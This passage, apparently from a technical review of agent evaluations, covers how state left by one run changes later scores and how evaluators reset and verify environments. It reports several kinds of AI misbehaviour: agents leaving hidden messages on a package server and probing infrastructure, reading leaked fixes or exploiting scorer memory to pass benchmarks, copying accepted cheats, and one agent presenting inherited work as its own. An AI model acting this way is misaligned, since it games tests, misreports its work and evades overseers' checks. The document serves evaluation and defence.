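OpenAI later used monitors to review the agents' reasoning in one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also increased. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced improvised communication and had probably made the model more likely to think of using the package server as a message board.

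This evidence suggests that the tendency grew during training and did not first appear in the July evaluation. It also shows that the model could have learned from the board, but not that it would have behaved differently without the board.

OpenAI offers another explanation. It had trained models to collaborate using an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to settings without it. The model was also becoming more persistent, and OpenAI's published graphs do not separate the two influences. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so training alongside OpenAI's board cannot be necessary for the behaviour. In July, the agents wrote messages in directory names instead of the plain files they had used in May, so they were not simply repeating an old method.

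A direct test would start with two copies of the model from before the board existed. Researchers would train one copy with the runs that used the board and the other without them, keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. They would then give both copies impossible tasks and a writable package server in a sealed environment. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the question because their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had restricted access to the model.

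### Clearing memory and changing accounts

The most reliable way to clear an agent's memory is to replace the whole store from outside the sandbox. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of attacks on agent memory, normally rebuilds the starting memory from the same clean source for every configuration. *DreamBench-SWE* gives each combination of model, seed, test condition, run and repository its own memory area. In *SkillBuffBench*, runs without memory start in a new workspace, never resume an old session and write nothing back for later runs, though they may reuse the credentials for calling the model.

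Asking the agent to clean up is much less effective. In PASB, users spent two turns asking MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete its notes, and about 75% of the saved claims remained. Failures still fell, from 35.3% to 29.9% with Hermes, so better behaviour is poor evidence that a note is gone. Anything made from the note, such as a summary or a skill, also has to be deleted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, treats deleting this derived material as part of recovering from bad memory.

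A new account starts without the old account's stored conversations and memories, unless the harness imports them. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* describes the prompt cache as shared across an organisation, so a new account in the same organisation may still use the old account's cache. Evaluators who need equal timing can wait for the cache to expire or begin each prompt with a different identifier to prevent an exact match, though neither step changes the model's weights.

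### Excluding runs and returning to earlier weights

If developers find an affected run before the next training update, they can leave it out. If they give it a reward of zero instead, R − b may be negative, in which case the update will discourage all the run's actions, including the legitimate ones. Developers who leave the run out also have to recalculate b without it. In the example with four runs, removing the copied success but keeping the old average would still penalise the three honest failures.

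Finding the affected runs is harder. An agent can read a note without writing one, so a search for posted messages would miss its run. Developers need records of what each run read from shared services, and may have to exclude a whole batch if those records are incomplete.

Once an affected run has changed the weights, deleting its transcript does not undo the change. Developers can return to a checkpoint saved before the first affected update and train again, but they lose all the useful training since then. The date when someone noticed the problem is too late a cutoff. At OpenAI, the first known message appeared on 12 May, but agents had been writing files to the server since April. Developers also have to repair the environment before retraining, or the new training may teach the same behaviour.

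OpenAI retired the model. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of it and of other models derived from it. It moved the affected family of checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts describes excluding affected runs or returning the model to an earlier checkpoint.

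Locking away a model's weights prevents new runs while preserving the model for possible research. But it does not change other models that already learned from its outputs, so developers have to trace those too. OpenAI's later discovery of another active checkpoint shows how easily an inventory of models can be incomplete.

### Training a behaviour out

Further training can suppress a learned behaviour, but the evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow sets of bad examples. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in these tests.

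In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found misbehavior that was harder to remove. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

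OpenAI is training models to stop and report broken tasks, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Its August accounts do not report testing the model behind the July incident before and after such training. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured came from adding its production software and standing instructions, so it is not evidence that the behaviour is gone from the weights. A retrained model therefore needs testing without those additions, on long and impossible tasks in a sealed environment where it could again leave messages for other runs.

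## How leftovers change later scores

A leftover can raise a later score by revealing an answer, or lower it by leading the next agent to repeat a failed approach. It can also make one run's result depend on another's when evaluators count the runs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Answers left in the sandbox

Many coding benchmarks ask agents to fix bugs that developers have already fixed. The benchmark's creators copy the project's repository and return its files to the version before the repair. But Git keeps the later commits (saved changes) in a hidden folder unless someone removes them, and an agent can find the repair there with an ordinary command. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered agents reading these later commits by November 2025. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the same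 flaw in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and points out that the model does not need to have memorised the answer during training.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search the centre's own evaluation records for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented. In the SWE-bench Verified records, Claude Opus 4 opened some future commits but never the official fix. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents found a solution accidentally included in a configuration file. CAISI's published rates for leaked answers cover only answers that agents found online, in at least 0.3% of Cybench records and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified records. They do not show how often answers inside the sandbox helped.

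Newer models have taken such answers far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The model extracted the repair from the Git history in 9% of them and found it on the web in 57%. When Jain closed both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain works for Cursor, which makes a coding agent, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on this benchmark, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

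*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code for preparing another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, removed future commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Its researchers ran eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after removing the remaining future commits, using the same agent program and changing only the Git history. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. A flaw that is identical for every agent can therefore still change their ranking, because some agents use it more than others.

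The size of the effect also depends on the agent program and its instructions. When Jain blocked access to both the history and the web on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on its reasoning setting. Jain also notes that agents looked for existing fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Removing future commits does not remove every copy of an answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that the Git history and a web search can lead to the same repair, so blocking only one is not enough. Older commits can also help an agent. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) deleted the official repair and everything after it, but a later audit of 386 transcripts found five more runs in which the agent had opened an earlier commit to a relevant file. Removing those earlier commits would have changed the task.

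CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends sharing transcripts. SWE-bench publishes the records of leaderboard submissions, which let outsiders later assess how much the Git flaw had affected the results.

### Image flaws, earlier runs and scorers

A future commit is a flaw in the starting image, so it is present before the first run and every reset restores it. The environment can therefore be clean in the sense defined earlier while the score is still wrong. Earlier trials created the Git history that helped Claude in Anthropic's tests, so that was a different problem.

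Evaluators have to correct the image if it contains the answer, or the reset if an earlier run left the answer behind. To tell which problem they have, they can run the task in a new sandbox with new copies of any shared services. An answer in the image will be there from the start, while one from an earlier run should be missing.

A scorer can leave answers behind as well. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for graphics processors, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts could not verify. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had sometimes avoided the correctness check, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

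The KernelBench task set ran its own reference program first, in the same process as the program under test. This left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A submitted program could then read the results by accessing memory outside its own area, instead of calculating them.

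Sakana AI's researchers later repeated this kind of optimization with a new system. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded the contaminated tasks. The contaminated tasks had several kinds of flaw, so the drop does not measure the effect of leftover memory alone.

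*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar fault in a benchmark that checks a database. The scorer reset the database, replayed the reference solution to work out the correct final state, and did not restore the state the agent had left. The benchmark's own harness used the score immediately, so it was unaffected. But the researchers' harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. In a test case they constructed, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

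### Final results and separate runs

Before evaluators report a success rate, they need to know that each result has settled (outcome finality) and that the runs have not affected each other (cross-run separation). Either condition can hold without the other, and Casheekar and Tangirala require different evidence for each. They judge both conditions over a period and within a system boundary that the evaluators declare in advance.

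Suppose agents have to book a meeting room through a service that processes requests after a short delay. If the harness waits for the service to confirm the booking before scoring run A, the result is final. But if the booking stays in the service, the agent in run B will find the room taken, so the runs are not independent.

Now suppose each run has its own copy of the service, but the harness scores each run as soon as the agent stops. Run A can no longer affect run B, but run A's result isn't final when the harness scores it, because the booking may still succeed or fail afterward.

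Whether a result is final also depends on what the evaluators claim. "The agent submitted the request before stopping", "the service confirmed it within 24 hours" and "the service eventually confirmed it" are three different outcomes. A check at the endpoint can settle the first and leave the other two open. Similarly, a limit of 30 actions is part of the outcome if the task is to succeed within 30 actions, but work already under way may still change the result if the limit only determines when the evaluators stop watching.

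Casheekar and Tangirala propose a rule for each condition. Evaluators should record a final success or failure only when they have blocked each operation that could change the result, followed it to its end, or shown that all its possible effects lead to the same result. They should count runs separately only when they have blocked each relevant route between the runs or shown that it can't affect their conditions or results. Otherwise, they should report the result as unresolved, or analyse the connected runs together.

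An evaluation with unresolved results can still be useful. If 110 of 200 runs succeeded, 70 failed and 20 are unresolved, the final success rate must be between 55% and 65%. An agent with a confirmed rate of 50% would still rank lower, but one with a confirmed rate of 60% could rank higher or lower.

### A replay with delayed writes

Casheekar and Tangirala tested the two conditions in August 2026 with recorded tool calls instead of a live model, so an agent's choices could not vary between conditions. The calls sent a value to a small local web service, which stored it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Each condition had 200 trials, 50 at each delay.

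To test finality, they compared three ways of scoring the same requests. To test separation, they used pairs of runs in which run A requested a write and run B began with fresh task data. Run B failed if A's write replaced the value B had set up.

| Question | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result final? | Score at the endpoint | All 150 delayed writes recorded as failures, although they later succeeded |
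| | Wait for the write, then score | 200 of 200 successes |
| | Cancel pending writes and confirm, then score | 50 successes and 150 confirmed cancellations |
| Are the runs separate? | Shared service | A changed B in 150 of 200 pairs |
| | Separate namespaces | A changed B in 0 of 200 pairs |
| | Wait for A's write, then reset and check the service | A changed B in 0 of 200 pairs |
| | A requests no write | B changed in 0 of 200 pairs |
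| | Shared service, but B runs before A | A changed B in 0 of 200 pairs |

Waiting and cancelling give opposite final results for the same 150 requests, so evaluators have to choose between them before they see the scores.

Resets need to come after pending work has finished. In the 50 pairs with no delay, A's write finished before B set up its own value, so B's setup overwrote A's value. In the other 150 pairs, A's write arrived after B's setup and replaced the new value. A harness that resets a service too early can have the same problem, even if the reset itself works perfectly.

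The researchers imposed the delays and the shared service themselves, so the replay shows how the errors happen but not how common they are. The repeated trials confirmed that the timing was stable, but they were not a sample of real evaluations, so 150 out of 150 is not an error rate for published benchmarks.

### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public papers and documentation of ten agent evaluations, as they stood on 15 August 2026, to see whether outsiders can check these conditions. In their review, "explicit" means the documents state a rule and the resources it covers, and "partial" means the rule's scope or evidence is incomplete.

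The last column gives the results for five of these benchmarks on the reset item in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025). This item covers whether evaluators fully clear old data and state before each new task.

| Benchmark | Unfinished work before scoring | Reset or deliberate retention | Evidence for counting runs separately | Checklist's reset item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial | Pass |
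| WorkArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial | Not assessed |
| OSWorld | Not reported | Explicit | Partial | Pass |
| SWE-bench | Partial | Explicit | Explicit | Pass |
| τ-bench | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit | Pass |
| ToolSandbox | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial | Not assessed |
| TheAgentCompany | Not reported | Partial | Partial | Not assessed |
| RE-Bench | Not reported | Partial | Partial | Not assessed |
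| Cybench | Not reported | Explicit | Partial | Pass |
| AgentCanary | Partial | Explicit | Explicit | Not assessed |

The largest gap is that none of the ten has a general rule for unfinished work, although two do not need one because their simulated tools finish each change before returning. RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, allows long computations and background processes, but its documents do not cover what happens to processes still running when the time is up.

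All five benchmarks covered by both reviews pass the checklist's reset item, but only SWE-bench and τ-bench have explicit evidence that supports counting runs separately. For Cybench, clearing the containers satisfies the checklist, while Casheekar and Tangirala also look for evidence about state outside the containers. The checklist has no item about whether background work has finished before scoring. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Casheekar and Tangirala used some of the checklist's findings as evidence for their own ratings.

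Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed passed the reset item. BIRD, which tests database queries, failed because its harness neither made the database read-only nor restored it between runs, so an agent could change the data for later tasks.

Zhu and colleagues classify the KernelBench leak inconsistently. In their main text, they use it to illustrate the reset item, but in their detailed assessment they pass KernelBench on that item and record the leak as a failure to keep answers away from the agent. The detailed assessment fits better because the scorer left the answer during the same run, so even a perfect reset between runs would not have prevented the leak.

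Casheekar and Tangirala chose their ten benchmarks to cover different kinds of lasting effects, not to represent the whole field. One reviewer classified all of them. A harness marked "not reported" may still stop its processes.

### The open-effects record

A transcript normally records an agent's request but may not record what happened to it after the run. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, a list of operations and resources that may still matter after the endpoint. The evaluator adds an entry when an action starts such an operation, then updates the entry at the endpoint and after every attempt to check, cancel or remove the operation or resource.

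An entry for one delayed write in their replay could look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run A, paired with run B |
| Starting event | The tool call that requested the write, and its time |
| Resource and controller | A stored value, controlled by the local web service |
| Handle | The request's identifier, for looking it up later |
| Status | Pending |
| Possible changes | The write may still succeed or fail |
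| Route to other runs | Run B can read the same stored value |
| Latest check | The service's last reported status and when the evaluator obtained it |
| Treatment in the analysis | Run A unresolved, and both runs counted as one unit |

The handle matters most in practice, because without it the evaluator may be unable to reliably tell whether the operation finished. The record also keeps an effect's real status separate from how the analysis treats it. For example, grouping two runs makes the statistics more accurate but doesn't resolve the pending write.

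Software around the agent's tools can create most entries in the record automatically, and process monitors can add others. Agents can report effects too, but evaluators should check those reports against the system's own records. An empty record is weak evidence that nothing remains, since the software may have missed an operation. A coding test without network access may need only a few entries about background processes, while a test on the open internet needs many more entries.

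### Inheriting failed work in SWE-Residual

Leftovers can change a score even when they don't contain a correct answer. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent starts with another agent's failed attempt at the same task.

The researchers first had three models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, attempt tasks from two benchmarks. In DeepSWE, agents change code repositories, while Terminal-Bench tasks can involve a whole machine. They kept attempts that the agent submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. Two people reviewed the remaining attempts and excluded those that were not coherent attempts at the task or whose tests did not match the request.

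Of the 207 attempts that passed this review, the researchers could rebuild and validate 198, covering 111 tasks:

- For the 165 DeepSWE attempts, they saved all the agent's changes as a patch and applied it to the original repository without creating a commit. The next agent could see the changes with ordinary Git commands, but not the first agent's commit messages.
- For the 33 Terminal-Bench attempts, they replayed the first agent's commands in a fresh environment. They then used CRIU to save the files and running processes, so each new run could start from the same machine state.

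Five other agents attempted each task from a clean start and from the rebuilt states. They received the original request and were not told about the earlier attempt. The tests, time limits and instructions stayed the same. The table gives their success rates.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, leftover work | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, leftover work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
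| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every agent scored 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower with the leftover work. The ranking changed too. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but trailed it by 15.2 points when both inherited failed work.

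The inherited work was often nearly right. The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Li and colleagues think agents used this work to decide what remained to be done and did not check it against the request, which they call acceptance bias. Depending on the agent, 58.9–88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited files, ran the visible tests and submitted after 43 steps without changing anything. When it had started from a clean state, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests that failed in this run.

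In 11 of 30 failed GPT-6-Sol runs that the researchers sampled, the agent identified the defect and tried to repair it, so accepting the defect does not explain every failure.

The comparison between clean and leftover starts is strong because the task, tests and agent are the same. But the researchers selected only failed attempts, so these drops do not estimate the average effect of forgetting to reset a sandbox. A leftover from a successful run could raise the next score. The agents could also have discarded all the changes and started again, but none did on DeepSWE. An agent trained to check inherited work might lose much less.

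### How one accepted cheat affects other agents

An agent can also change later scores by leaving behind an example of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. Agents were instructed not to write code specifically for the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

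Each agent had a private copy of the task, but agents in teams could also read a shared file of earlier submissions. The file labelled submissions "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. In one experiment, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Luna often cheated even with no cheat to copy, probably because it was told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not told this.

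Marking the cheat as wrong gave limited protection. When Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file cheated. Even with a rejection label, the file still contains a working method. Deleting rejected cheats from the file is a more direct remedy for evaluators, but Vaid did not test whether it would stop the spread.

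Warning agents early worked better than correcting them later. In teams where the file did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one honest agent warned the team in chat, and 2 did after two honest agents warned it. But once the file had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

The effect partly carried over to a second problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the difference in this test, but saved notes had a larger effect in PASB, where agents recorded users' claims.

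Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be much lower on tasks that agents can complete honestly.

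### The statistics of linked runs

Links between runs can distort a measure of reliability even when they leave the average score unchanged. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time. If three runs are independent, the probability that all three succeed is

0.6³ = 0.216, or 21.6%.

If the first run completely determines the other two, the probability that all three succeed is 60%. The agent looks almost three times as reliable as it would if the runs were independent, although its success rate in any one run is the same. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, reports the probability that k independent runs all succeed as pass^k. Casheekar and Tangirala note that evaluators can still calculate pass^k when runs are linked, but it no longer measures that probability.

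However, the same link lowers the probability of at least one success, from 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% with three independent runs to 60% with three fully linked runs.

Partial links also reduce the amount of information in an evaluation. Suppose there are n runs in equal groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. A value of 0 means no correlation, and 1 means that runs in a group always have the same result. If different groups are independent, the effective sample size is

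n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 200 runs in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, this is

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 200 / 3.7 ≈ 54.

The average is then about as precise as one from 54 independent runs. At a 60% success rate, the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to about 13. If a second agent scored 70% in a test of the same size, the difference would be statistically significant with independent runs but not with these linked ones.

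Correlation between runs reduces the effective sample size most when groups are large. If 1,200 runs all share one message board, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces them to about 92 effective runs. Vaid's network experiment had a related problem, with 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in one type of network and 26% in the other, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. Agents within a network could influence each other, so adding more agents could not replace adding more networks.

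Evaluators need several groups with separate services and similar tasks to estimate the correlation, because one large group gives them nothing independent to compare it with. With ten runs per group and a true success rate of 60%, group scores should typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points if the runs are independent, and by about 30 points if the correlation is 0.3. Harder tasks in one group can also cause some of this variation, so evaluators should give every group the same tasks or assign tasks at random.

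Grouping corrects the uncertainty but not a biased average. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time from a clean start. If it inherits a successful attempt it succeeds 95% of the time, and if it inherits a failed one it succeeds 20% of the time. When every run starts from what the previous one left, the long-run success rate p satisfies

p = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p), which gives p = 80%.

Even with a wider margin of error, 80% would still be the score of an agent that inherits earlier work. Evaluators have to repeat the runs from a clean start to estimate the 60%.

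## Verifying that nothing persists

Evaluators find only the leftovers they check for. If they search only a sandbox's home folder, they could miss a note in the package cache or in a database on another machine. The sandbox's own tools may also give false results if an agent has taken control of the kernel. Evaluators get better evidence by inspecting the environment from outside, and better still by testing whether anything passes from one run to the next. For a few small devices, researchers have proved that a reset leaves nothing a later program could detect.

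Published evaluations often describe a cleanup but no check that it worked. According to Casheekar and Tangirala, WorkArena, which tests agents on office tasks in a web browser, documents how it removes what each task created but reports no check that everything was restored. Li and colleagues say AgentCanary gives each task a new container and resets the environment between tasks, but their description of this isolation mentions no test of it.

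### Comparing the environment with a known-good record

Before the first run, evaluators record what a clean environment contains. After a reset, they record its contents again and compare the two records. They should collect both records from outside the sandbox and store them where no agent can change them.

| What to compare | How to read it from outside | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
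| Files | Attach a copy of the disk to another machine, read-only, and compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file | Data in memory or in the blocks of deleted files |
| Processes | Examine a copy of the VM's memory, taken from the host | A job that an outside service will start later |
| Accounts | Query the service that manages logins, using an administrator's own credentials | Accounts at other organisations |
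| Open ports | Scan the machine from another one | A program that only makes outgoing connections |
| Database contents | Export the rows and settings through a separate account | Copies in caches and backups |

Hashes catch changes that a file listing would not. If an agent replaces one character in a startup script, the file's name and size stay the same, but its hash changes.

Verification time depends on how much data evaluators read. Hashing a 20-gigabyte disk at 500 megabytes per second takes 40 seconds, so hashing the disks of 10,000 sandboxes would take about 111 hours of reading. Containers are faster to verify because their image layers are read-only. Evaluators can verify the image once and then check that each new container's writable layer holds only what the setup script put there.

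False alarms take up disk time, and a person also has to look at them. *Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) describes PolDet, a tool that looks for "polluting" software tests, which change something other tests share. It compares the shared memory and the file system before and after each test. In 26 Java projects with 6,105 tests, PolDet reported 324 polluters. The researchers inspected them and judged that 194 could easily affect another test, so about 40% of the reports did not matter much.

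An operating system also changes files, such as logs and temporary files, every time it starts. Evaluators can identify these ordinary changes by building two clean environments and comparing them. They should keep the resulting list of exceptions short, because anything an agent left behind could be in a folder that the comparison ignores.

Evaluators can use activity records to find other places where state may remain. AgentCanary's sandbox can record the processes, file changes and network connections that follow from each of the agent's tool calls. If the record shows a connection to a database that the comparison doesn't cover, evaluators can add that database.

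A perfect match shows only that the environment is the same as when it was recorded, so the comparison cannot detect an answer that was already in the image.

### Planting markers for a later run to find

A comparison can show that something changed, but not whether a later run could access it. Evaluators can test this directly by storing a random string, called a marker, during one run and searching for it from within the next.

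LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a test of this kind for agents built on Anthropic's Claude. It has two parts:

- **Memory.** In the first session, a user tells the agent a random secret. In the second, the user asks whether the agent knows it. A judge model then reads the reply and looks for any knowledge of the secret, including a paraphrase.
- **Files.** In the first session, the agent writes a random string to a known location, and the evaluation checks the tool's output to confirm that the write succeeded. In the second, the agent tries to read the same location. The evaluation scans the results of all its tool calls for the string, whichever tool the agent used.

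Each part receives its own score. In LatticeFlow's example of a failure, the agent shows no knowledge of the secret but can still read the old file, so passing one part is not evidence of passing the other.

The file test gives stronger evidence because it relies on tool output rather than on what the agent reports. An agent could have the secret in its prompt and not mention it. Evaluators who control the harness can check for this by searching for the secret in the full text of the second session's first request to the model.

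A negative result also needs a control. If the agent in the second session never tries to open the file, no tool call returns the string, and the test passes even if the file is still there. Evaluators should place a different marker in the second session's own sandbox and confirm that the search finds it. LatticeFlow's example reports list the agent's tool calls, so a reader can at least check whether the agent looked for the file.

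The test takes only a few short sessions, but it covers just one secret and one file location. It would still pass if agents were exchanging messages through a package server. Evaluators can extend it by planting a different string in each place that a run can write to, such as a host volume, the name of a package-server entry, a database row and the agent's memory file. If a later run finds one of the strings, evaluators can tell which route it came through. For the public internet, evaluators should use their own website so that the test does not leave more material on other people's sites.

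An exact search for a marker string will miss a marker that an agent has summarised, compressed or encrypted. It can also miss a delayed write that hasn't yet taken effect, so evaluators should repeat the search after the longest delay they expect. Markers from earlier tests may also remain. Using new strings for each test, and keeping a list of them, prevents evaluators from mistaking an old marker for a new leak.

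### What 300 clean probes can establish

Call each attempt to pass a marker from one run to the next a probe, and let p be the probability that a probe leaks. If n probes are independent, the probability that none of them leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 300 probes,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

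If n probes find no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is approximately 3/n. With 300 clean probes, the limit is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000.

A rate just under 1% may still be too high, because it would mean about 100 affected runs in an evaluation of 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the search finds every leaked marker. If it finds only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(nd), so missing half the leaks raises the limit from 1% to 2%. Evaluators can estimate d by deliberately leaving markers in place and measuring what fraction the search finds.

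The independence of the probes matters more. If all 300 probes use one host that leaks either every time or never, they amount to a single probe, and the same formula with n = 1 gives a limit of 95%. Spreading the probes over many hosts, days and server restarts makes the figure of 1% more credible.

The limit also applies only to the kind of leak that evaluators tested for. Three hundred searches that find no leftover file in `/tmp` place no limit on leaks through a database, and more searches of the same folder would not help.

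### Assigning an agent to search for traces

Markers test only the routes that evaluators have thought of. To find others, evaluators can put an agent in a newly reset environment, give it the same permissions as the agents under test, and tell it to look for evidence of earlier runs. The agent should report the exact file, entry or message it finds, so that a person or program can check it.

The instruction is necessary because agents doing ordinary tasks can't be relied on to report leftover state. Li and colleagues found that in the SWE-Residual run where Gemini-3.8-Flash submitted another agent's work unchanged, the model described the work as its own in its final message. An evaluator reading that message would have had no reason to suspect that the sandbox was not clean.

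A searching agent can also make mistakes, so evaluators should measure its accuracy. They can hide traces in some environments, leave others clean, and not tell the agent which is which. Suppose it finds 90% of the hidden traces and wrongly reports one in 10% of the clean environments. If 10 of 1,000 real sandboxes contain leftovers, it will find about nine and raise about 99 false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if a program can quickly check each report, but the agent's report alone would be poor evidence.

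The search takes model time, and the agent may change the environment or use a credential it finds. Evaluators should therefore revoke any credentials and then run the search in a disposable copy without access to outside systems. It also helps to use the same model that the evaluation tests, because a weaker model may overlook a message that a stronger one would recognise, such as text in a directory name.

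An agent that reports no remaining state may have found none, stopped searching early or left something out of its report. Its tool calls show where it searched, which is more informative than a statement that the environment is clean.

### Changing the order of runs

If two runs share no state, their order should not affect their results. Software testers use this principle because automated tests often share files or memory by accident. In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 96 tests whose results depended on other tests. Such dependence could hide real faults or produce false reports of faults.

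Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of finding dependent tests. The simplest is to reverse the order, and another is to shuffle it repeatedly. A more thorough method runs every sequence up to a chosen length, such as two, in a new environment each time. With 50 agent tasks, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, which take 4,900 runs before any repetition. Testing only pairs also misses effects that need three runs, for example when one run stores an encrypted file, a second stores the key, and a third needs both.

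Agents are harder to test this way than ordinary programs because their results vary even when nothing has leaked. A task that succeeds in one order and fails in the other may have failed by chance. Evaluators can remove this variation by replaying a fixed series of tool calls, as Casheekar and Tangirala did in their experiment with delayed writes.

A replay tests the environment well, but only for the actions in its script, and a live agent may find a route the script doesn't include. It therefore makes sense to use replays for frequent checks, but also to randomise the order of the real runs and record which run followed which on every host and service.

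### Comparing reused and newly built environments

Evaluators can also run the same tasks in two groups of environments, one reset after earlier use and the other newly built. If the reset works, the groups should behave alike.

SWE-Residual is a good model for this because only the starting state differed between its two groups. When an infrastructure fault interrupted a run, Li and colleagues repeated it from an independent copy of the same state instead of counting it as a failure. Otherwise, the effects of a failing disk on a reused host could have been mistaken for the effects of misleading files.

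In the same study, Gemini-3.8-Flash failed 75.4% of the time when it inherited earlier work on code-repository tasks it had completed from a clean start. Looking only at past successes exaggerates the effect, because an agent that succeeded partly by luck will sometimes fail a second clean attempt too. Evaluators should therefore compare all clean runs with all runs that inherited work, and repeat some clean runs to measure how much results vary between identical starts.

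Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If agents succeed 60% of the time in new environments, a test with about 95 runs in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop to 55% with the same reliability takes about 1,530 runs in each group. Comparing details such as the first files an agent opens, or the time until its first package download, may reveal a leak in fewer runs than comparing final scores.

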